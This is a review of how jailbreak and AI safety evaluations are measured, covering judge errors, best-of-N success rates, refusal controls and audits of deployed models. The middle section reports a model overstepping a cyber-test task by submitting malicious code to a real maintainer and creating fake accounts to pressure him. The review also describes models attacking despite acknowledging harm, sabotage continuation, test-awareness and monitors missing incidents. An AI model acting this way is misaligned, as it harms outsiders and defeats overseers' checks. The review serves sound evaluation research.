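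Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks that best prevent refusals also make models less capable. To separate a model's ability to answer from its willingness, they first applied 37 jailbreaks to a model that answers harmful requests anyway, so any fall in its scores had to come from reduced ability. They then gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals elsewhere tended to lower the quality of the answers. A judge that checks only for refusals would score these jailbreaks highly and miss the drop in quality.

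The moderation tool's results show why average error can mislead. Its typical error was 0.20 over all responses, slightly lower than one language-model judge's, but 0.76 on responses that people considered at least partly harmful. The tool gave low scores to nearly everything, which is usually right when most attacks fail.

A rubric score still doesn't measure real harm. A response can be specific and convincing but wrong, and scoring it doesn't require anyone to try the instructions.

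### How often judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six published judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. Five are sets of instructions for a general language model, and the study ran them all on the same model so that only the method would differ. The sixth is the HarmBench classifier.

JADES, a judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3 and 95.2 per cent. The StrongREJECT rubric came second, at 89.5 and 93.0 per cent. This is some evidence that the rubric still works when a different model applies it, but it doesn't validate the model that Nguyen and colleagues used.

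Accuracy is easy to overrate when most attacks fail. People labelled only 73 of the 330 responses in the second set as successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would be right 78 per cent of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5 per cent of the time. We can work out from its other published scores that it caught 55 of the 73 successes and counted 30 failures as successes, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false. It would still report an attack success rate of 26 per cent, close to the 22 per cent from human labels, because the two kinds of error partly cancelled.

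The second set comes from the developers of one of the six judges. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27 per cent accuracy for its own judge on this set, but JailMeter did worse than JADES in the later comparison, which used a different underlying model. A judge combines instructions with a model, so a result for one combination may not hold for another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench's, on 6,642 human-labelled responses to five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench judge's accuracy was as low as 45 per cent for one combination of model and attack, compared with 88 per cent on the first set in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

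Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. They collected labels only for responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. This removed the easy cases and kept many of the harmless responses that a judge is most likely to mislabel. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to responses that had already been marked as harmful. It is still a serious problem, because an attack success rate counts the responses that a judge marks as harmful.

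The four judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a majority vote can also be wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that changing the text around a harmful answer, without removing the harm, could fool every language-model judge it tested. A dedicated classifier resisted those changes but failed when an attacker could use its weights.

### Success in one attempt and in many

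Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a comparison of success rates can fail. The rates may estimate different quantities, or they may estimate the same quantity poorly. They compare the first problem to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. The same problem arises in jailbreak studies when one attack gets more attempts than another, and even a perfect judge wouldn't correct for it.

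Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 per cent for one attempt, about 60 per cent for 90 attempts and 98 per cent for 400. The reported success rate rises because more attempts are allowed, although the attack is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt.

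Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues compared jailbreak attacks using different numbers of responses. Huang and colleagues reported 89 per cent success for their own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31 per cent for a rival, but their attack generated 392 responses per request and used the most promising one, while the rival was given only one response.

Repeating a request can be surprisingly effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature, and the judge counted at least one success for 83 per cent of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 per cent on this model, and most of the others scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a new attack that gets 50 attempts should at least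 do better than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

Some of the 83 per cent aren't jailbreaks, however many attempts they took, because the requests were harmless. The requests include questions about how to use adult dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline.

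Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 requests that are more clearly harmful. They sent each one to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of the three judges had found a success. With 100 responses, the keyword judge counted a success for every request, the classifier for 80 per cent and the rubric judge for 50 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also read the responses informally and estimated the figure at about 42 per cent. Some of the other apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

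The formula shows how a model could score 0 per cent on one test and 50 per cent on the other. If every request had a 0.7 per cent chance of success per response, at least one of 100 attempts at a request would succeed about half the time. A test with one response to each of 50 requests would record no successes about 70 per cent of the time.

### Requests that differ in difficulty

The value of p varies between requests, which affects how much extra attempts raise the success rate. Suppose two models each have an average p of 0.01. In the first, p is 0.01 for every request, so 90 attempts succeed on 60 per cent of requests. In the second, p is 0.1 for a tenth of the requests and zero for the rest, so 90 attempts succeed on only 10 per cent. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two models.

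*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters 1 and 99, the distribution also has an average of 1 per cent, and it gives 48 per cent success after 90 attempts.

Raising the temperature can change the spread of p without changing its average. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 sampling settings on Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single response stayed at around 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Many requests became harder to break, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is enough when there are 49 attempts. A researcher who reported only the 49-response rate could conclude that high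 temperatures make models less safe on every response.

The number of responses allowed per request can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed the fictional scenarios one response per request and rewriting up to 25. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64 per cent to 32. When they allowed each attack up to five responses, the fictional scenarios had the higher rate, 66 per cent to 16. The number of responses doesn't fully explain the reversal, because rewriting was also cut from five starting points to one.

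For the fictional scenarios, only the number of responses changed. If each attempt had a 32 per cent chance of success on every request, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 85 per cent of the time. The observed rate was 66 per cent, as we would expect if some requests are much harder than others, although with 50 requests and one run, chance could explain part of the gap.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how dependable an attack is. If each of five independent attempts has a 50 per cent chance of success, at least one succeeds 97 per cent of the time, but all five succeed only 3 per cent of the time. The first rate is relevant to an attacker who needs one good answer and can recognise it, and the second to one who has to rely on whatever comes back.

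Many attacks have adjustable settings, and trying several is another way to get more attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the share of requests broken by the best single setting with the share broken by at least one setting. The second share was 18 to 33 percentage points higher across two families of attack and three models. Souly and colleagues similarly compared whole jailbreak methods. The best single method had an average score of about 0.74 on each of three models, but choosing the best method for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99.

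### How judge errors change the rate

Even when two rates count attempts in the same way, the judge can distort the comparison. Let α be the true share of responses that are successful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes add α × TPR to the reported rate and failures add (1 − α) × FPR, so the expected rate is

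α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR

Suppose two systems each give 1,000 responses with α = 0.10, so each has 100 real successes, and a judge catches 90 of them. If the judge's false positive rate is 5 per cent on the first system, it also counts 45 of the 900 failures as successes, and the reported rate is 13.5 per cent. If its false positive rate is 30 per cent on the second, it counts 270 failures as successes, and the reported rate is 36 per cent. The second system looks almost three times as vulnerable, though both have the same true success rate.

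When α is low, false positives matter more than misses, because there are many more failures than successes to misjudge. A judge that missed half of the first system's real successes would lower that system's measured rate by only 4 points.

A comparison between two systems can still be unfair when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's responses are real successes and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both systems. Its errors are mostly false positives for one system and mostly misses for the other, so the reported success rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

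A judge can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook one type of harmless response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks, since some attacks produce far more garbled text than others.

If researchers know the two error rates, they can reverse the formula:

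α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 for the first system and (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.60 for the second, both of which equal 0.10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from a sample of human-labelled responses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes two weaknesses of the correction. If the judge is poor, TPR and FPR are close together, and the formula divides by the small difference between them. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a 1-point error in the reported rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate. Researchers may also be tempted to reuse one set of error rates for several models, which works only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Applying the first system's error rates to the second would give a corrected rate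 of about 36 per cent, with no improvement.

Multiple attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 per cent, chance of reporting at least one false success in 50 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a judge could report a success rate of nearly 40 per cent for an attack that never works, although its false positive rate would look excellent in a test on single responses.

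*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack making up to 10,000 attempts at each request seems to benefit from the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that human labellers confirmed, and this attack fell to last place. The correction removes false successes but doesn't add real ones that the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low. The paper suggests collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first, because several are less likely to all be false than one is.

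### Harmless requests as a control

Researchers can measure a judge's false positives without labelling anything by giving it responses to harmless requests. These requests contain no attack, so every success the judge reports is an error. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* did this with a common yes-or-no jailbreak judge and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The judge marked 61 to 70 per cent of the responses as successful jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it gave was almost exactly 1 minus the refusal rate, so it added nothing to a count of refusals. The paper therefore reports no attack success rates and uses a separate judge to count refusals.

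Harmless requests are also a control on the model. Many attacks disguise a request by encoding its text, and evaluators usually count how often models refuse the disguised harmful requests. A high refusal rate could mean the model detects the harm or refuses anything that looks odd. The paper disguised 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics in the same way, then compared the refusal rates.

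| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Disguised: harmful | Disguised: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Judged only on disguised harmful requests, the four models look almost equally safe, with Llama slightly ahead. But Llama refuses disguised harmless requests just as often. Disguising the requests shrinks the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which the paper calls the harm gap, from 82 points to zero. Qwen still has a gap of 61 points. Mistral looks much safer when requests are disguised because it refuses more of the harmful ones, but its refusals of harmless requests rise even more.

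The paper objects that the usual metric gives nearly the same score to a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and one that doesn't. It takes no position on whether models should refuse all disguised text, which is arguably sensible since few ordinary users send it.

The disguised requests came with instructions telling the model that the text was encoded. A further control gave the models those instructions with ordinary, readable text. Llama then refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, so the instructions alone removed most of its harm gap. For Qwen, the instructions made almost no difference, and the altered letters caused the loss of the gap. The result also depends on the kind of encoding, since Llama kept an 18-point gap with a second kind.

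Without harmless controls, an evaluator can also miss an improvement. The paper tested Tülu 3 after the first and last of its three training stages. Refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99 to 94 per cent, which would usually count as worse, though the change is small enough that it could be due to chance. Meanwhile, refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79 to 48 per cent, so the harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points.

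### When rankings survive a change of judge

A flawed judge can still rank two systems correctly if its TPR and FPR are the same for both. By the judge-error formula, the difference between their reported rates is then the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12, but the order stays the same. The ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between the systems.

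This may explain why rankings of models seem more stable than rankings of attacks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used a keyword judge to score 79 models on a shared set of attacks, and a language-model judge to score them on a sample of those attacks. The correlation between the two judges was 0.86 for success rates and 0.87 for model rankings. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Vicuna was also the most vulnerable model overall and Llama 2 the least with all three judges, although the ranking of attacks changed completely.

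When every model gets the same attacks, a judge probably makes similar errors on each model's responses, and the models differ widely in how often they refuse. Changing the attack changes the style of the responses, and so the judge's errors. With a correlation of 0.87, models with similar scores can still swap places in the ranking, and the correlation doesn't show which judge reports the right success rate.

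Judges also agree more when there is less to interpret. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a second language model to regrade answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6 per cent of verdicts, and the ranking of the nine models tested hardly changed. At least some of these tasks have fixed answers, such as true or false, whereas a jailbreak judge has to decide how much help counts as harmful.

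*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) is a study of guardrails, the filters that developers add around a model. Four judges scored the same saved responses and reported noticeably different success rates. Much of the disagreement was over responses that set out the working structure of an attack but left out the harmful part. The study's conclusions come from comparing two versions of each prompt with the same judge, and they held when the researchers rescored everything with a second judge. The paper warns against comparing its success rates with those from papers that used a different judge.

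## Evidence from safety leaderboards and audits of deployed models

A researcher can isolate a metric's effect by changing only the scoring and keeping the model, prompts and responses the same. Few leaderboards or audits of deployed models do this. But a leaderboard's published results can show whether its score behaves like a measure of a single property, and some audits measure the same model in several ways and get conflicting results.

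### Saturated datasets

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, tests models on five datasets and averages the results into one score. Four of the datasets are used to measure how models respond to harmful prompts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses the leaderboard's results for 81 models to examine whether those four measure a single attribute, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests.

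Three of the four datasets were saturated. Almost every model passed almost every prompt, and the average pass rates were between 92 and 94 per cent. These datasets barely separate the 81 models on the leaderboard, though they might still separate weaker ones. The average pass rate on the fourth dataset, HarmBench, was 67 per cent.

Any difference in refusal between these models must therefore come mostly from HarmBench, and averaging across the five datasets shrinks it. If two models differ by 20 points on HarmBench and tie on the other four datasets, their overall scores differ by only 4 points.

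### Dimensionality

The version of HarmBench that Stewart and colleagues analysed contains 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 harmful requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. A single score for all three kinds of prompt makes sense if one underlying tendency, which psychologists call a dimension, explains which prompts each model passes.

Prompts can differ in difficulty and still measure one dimension. If they do, a model that refuses subtle harmful requests should also refuse blatant ones, and we could place all the models on a single scale of how likely they are to refuse. One scale isn't enough if some models refuse nearly all the direct requests but reproduce song lyrics, while others do the reverse.

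Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise. In its one-dimensional form, the probability that model i passes prompt j is

1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the prompt's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. With more dimensions, each model has several abilities. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted different versions of the formula to the rest, and tested how well each version predicted the hidden ones. The table converts their error measure, log-loss, into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each version gave to the observed outcomes.

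| Version | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, as in the formula | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, same sharpness for every prompt | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, one per kind of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-dimensional version beats the best one-dimensional version, which is the fairest comparison, by about 5 percentage points. Using the formula's own result as the baseline exaggerates the benefit of adding dimensions, because a simpler version outperforms the formula. The three-dimensional version still won in all five random splits of the data.

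Copyright prompts account for much of the separation. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while ability on copyright prompts correlated at 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues think that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. When they dropped the copyright prompts, two dimensions still predicted better than one in every split, but the second dimension raised the typical probability only from about 75 to 76 per cent. A single refusal score therefore approximates results on direct and contextual requests much better than results on the whole dataset.

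### Differential item functioning

Two models with equal ability should have the same chance of passing a given prompt, whoever built them. If they don't, the prompt shows differential item functioning, which suggests that something other than the intended ability affects the result. The test for this compares groups of models only after matching them on ability, so it doesn't measure which group does better overall.

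Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched models on a single HarmBench score, the two groups differed on 13 of the 398 prompts. When they scored the three kinds of prompt separately and matched models within each kind, only one prompt still showed a difference.

A combined score can create such differences. Suppose a benchmark has 100 direct requests and 100 copyright requests. One developer's models each pass 90 of the direct requests and 50 of the copyright ones, and another's each pass 50 and 90. All the models score 140, so the test counts them as equally able. It then flags the prompts because the first group does better on direct requests and the second on copyright requests, even though none of the prompts is unusual.

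Separate scores would remove the flags even though the developers in this example differ, because the new scores count that difference as ability. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't take the drop from 13 flags to one as proof that the developers' models behave alike. They also compared closed models with open-weight ones and found no flagged prompts, although the closed models averaged 78 per cent and the open ones 51.

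Stewart and colleagues set the cut-off for flagging a prompt using simulations in which the developer made no difference, so that only 5 per cent of simulations would produce any false flags. But models from one developer share training data and methods, so the results from the 21 OpenAI models are not independent. A quirk shared by one developer's models can look like strong evidence because it appears many times. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the 13 flags.

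Stewart and colleagues' results also depend on HELM's scoring. Two language models judged each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks. They didn't test whether HarmBench's original classifier would produce a different pattern of passes.

### A real attack, replayed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what AI models can do, including in cyberattacks. AISI gave models access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, it found that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had gone beyond its task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm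 resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To find out whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with different information. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, software has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then did one of two things:

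- They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its commands, and recorded whether it went on with the attack.
- They asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, which the clarifications should have made unnecessary, it continued in 3 of 25.

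Someone who tested Mythos 5 only by asking questions would have concluded that it would leave the maintainer alone once it had the facts.

### What an attack rate measures

An attack rate is direct evidence of what a model does, but only from a particular starting point and under a particular definition of an attack. The replay began with an attack already under way and counted both preparing to continue the attack and completing it. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new scenarios that began without an attack in progress, and counted how often the model delivered malicious code to an outsider. They read the models' written reasoning to identify the main reason each model gave when it stopped short.

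| Model | Delivered malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

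GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero here, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. In the replay, GPT-5.5 often continued, while Opus 5.5 never did. The 8 per cent figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text length limit before the test ended.

The starting point also mattered in AISI's sabotage tests. Neither of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. A zero rate of starting sabotage therefore doesn't imply a low rate of continuing it.

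### What a stated judgement measures

Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked about it directly, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the attacks. But its answers don't show that it took the harm into account while working on its task. Across the models in the replay, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

The gap between models' answers and actions also depends on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked even when they had answered yes. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Both comparisons used the same attacks, so the change in wording alone removed most of the evidence of a gap in the other three.

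Models often gave poor reasons for their answers. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its responses, Mythos 5 cited as evidence an instruction file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep one. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call the pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the training process, so their evidence for that cause is indirect.

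### What voiced suspicion measures

A model may behave better if it suspects its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of the new scenarios. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered that it was a test of alignment (whether it acts as intended) 45 per cent of the time.

Neither figure measures the share of runs in which suspicion affected the model's behaviour. A model can act on a suspicion without writing it down, so 2 per cent may be too low, and 45 per cent may be too high because the later question could have prompted the suspicion.

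Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5 and voiced far more suspicion that they were being tested. The improvement could come from better values or from a better ability to spot tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which. Comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion wouldn't settle this, since the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways.

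A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated can have the opposite effect, because the model may attack more freely if it believes nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat an attack as important evidence even if the model says the setting is fake.

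Most of these figures also depend on a judge. Opus 5 classified all the transcripts, including its own.

### Would an audit detect a higher risk?

A clean audit is reassuring only if the audit would have flagged a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if the audit catches the flaw nine times out of ten, but only to about 8 per cent if it catches the flaw two times out of ten.

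Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Two of its reasons are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that testing has missed. The second relies partly on Anthropic's own alignment tests. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

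METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

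One can agree with Anthropic's estimate and reject most of its evidence, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whether or not an audit can detect its intentions. But that argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and the case for safety would then depend more on the alignment tests. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the publication process.

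Auditors can estimate how much an audit misses by running it on known cases. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for more. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

Four cases are too few to establish a high detection rate. A search that caught half of such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's routine monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look justified.

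### Interpretability tools in system cards

If a model might hide its suspicions, we would like to look for them in its activations. Anthropic has done this for system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used interpretability tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 to look for unvoiced awareness of being tested, unvoiced negative emotions, and reasoning about how a grader would score the model's work.

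Nobody has an independent record of the right answer to these questions. If a tool describes an activation as "suspects a test", the researcher can't use the model's written reasoning to verify that description, because the point is to find what the reasoning leaves out. Asking the model isn't a reliable check either, since its answer may be wrong or may come from the question itself. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards present most of these examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

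Developers have some evidence that the tools work. In auditing games, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word it must not reveal, and test whether a tool helps an investigator find it. Several tools do help, but a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. This makes it easy to notice, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt itself.

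### Predicting what a change of prompt will do

Karvonen and colleagues built a test from ordinary behaviour. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second language model pick out unexpected behaviour.
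3. Have it edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have an independent judge check how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The misleading names were evidently the main cause.

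The test uses claims such as "renaming the inputs would change this behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 points or less. The test leaves out claims that fall in between, so each question has a clear answer. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits that the investigating model predicted might change the behaviour.

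Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without one of three tools for reading the target model's activations. Two of the tools describe activations in ordinary language, and the third uses sparse autoencoders to list the most active features.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models. The result held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another model spent a night tuning each tool's prompts and settings. The tools changed the predictor's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped.

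The outputs nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but they rarely connected the two. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour.

There may also have been little room for better predictions. Karvonen and colleagues don't know how well the best possible predictor could do without running the experiment, and models they trained on thousands of such results did no better than Opus 4.8 reading the conversation. They also excluded activation patching and steering, because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment. The negative result therefore applies only to reading activations, and the circuit methods remain untested.

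The training experiment also bears on how much to trust a model's account of itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict their own reactions to edited prompts and, with the same kind of data, each other's reactions. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves, so there was no sign that either had special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

### Why the test has to be a proxy

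Anyone who can run the model can answer the questions in this test without a tool, by editing the prompt and seeing how the output changes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is largely unavoidable. Interpretability tools are most valuable where no other method can check the answer, but a tool can't be scored without a known answer. They therefore use questions of the same form (why did the model do this unusual thing?) whose answers an experiment can reveal. A tool that does well on these deserves more trust on questions that can't be checked, and they regard failure as a bad sign for harder cases.

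They accept that this works only as far as the two sets of questions overlap. The overlap is probably greater for some claims in system cards than for others. The tools failed on questions about causes, such as whether awareness of a test made a model behave well. Checking whether the model was aware at all is closer to finding a concept that the text doesn't mention, which the tools did successfully in auditing games.

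Some researchers defend the tools as a source of ideas to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published examples. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Opus could guess the cause of each behaviour from a description of it. But Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier, and four examples can't show that a tool never suggests anything new.

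## When a finding about a metric supports a claim about behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues needed a proxy because nobody can check the answers to the questions they care about most. Refusal is easier to study because researchers can generate responses and read them, so they use token metrics mainly to save time and computing power. Showing that a token metric correlates with refusal isn't enough to justify using it.

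### Equal effects on the proxy and the target

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a formal condition for replacing one outcome with another. They write about experiments on training, where the treatment is a change to the training recipe, such as adding mathematical text. The effect of a treatment is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. A proxy outcome is valid for a particular treatment if

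effect of the treatment on the proxy = effect of the treatment on the target

The same condition makes sense for interpretability if we count an ablation or a steering vector as the treatment.

An invented example shows how a metric can correlate almost perfectly with a behaviour and still fail the condition. The metric is the probability that a response opens with "I can't", and the behaviour is refusal, measured as the share of responses that a careful reader counts as refusals. A researcher measures both on four groups of requests, then ablates one component and measures them again.

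| Requests | Opening, before | Refused, before | Opening, after | Refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Borderline | 30% | 35% | 4% | 33% |
| Serious | 60% | 55% | 8% | 53% |
| Extreme | 95% | 90% | 17% | 86% |
| Average | 47.5% | 47.5% | 7.5% | 45.5% |

Before the ablation, the two measures have the same average and a correlation of 0.997 across the four groups. The ablation lowers the opening probability by 40 points but the refusal rate by only 2, because the model now starts most of its refusals with other words, such as "Unfortunately". Recalculating the correlation on the ablated model wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is still 0.99. The measures correlate because both rise with the harmfulness of the request, whereas the ablated component affects only the wording.

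In Habibi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning improved the models on the opening metric but made them slightly worse according to the judge's labels.

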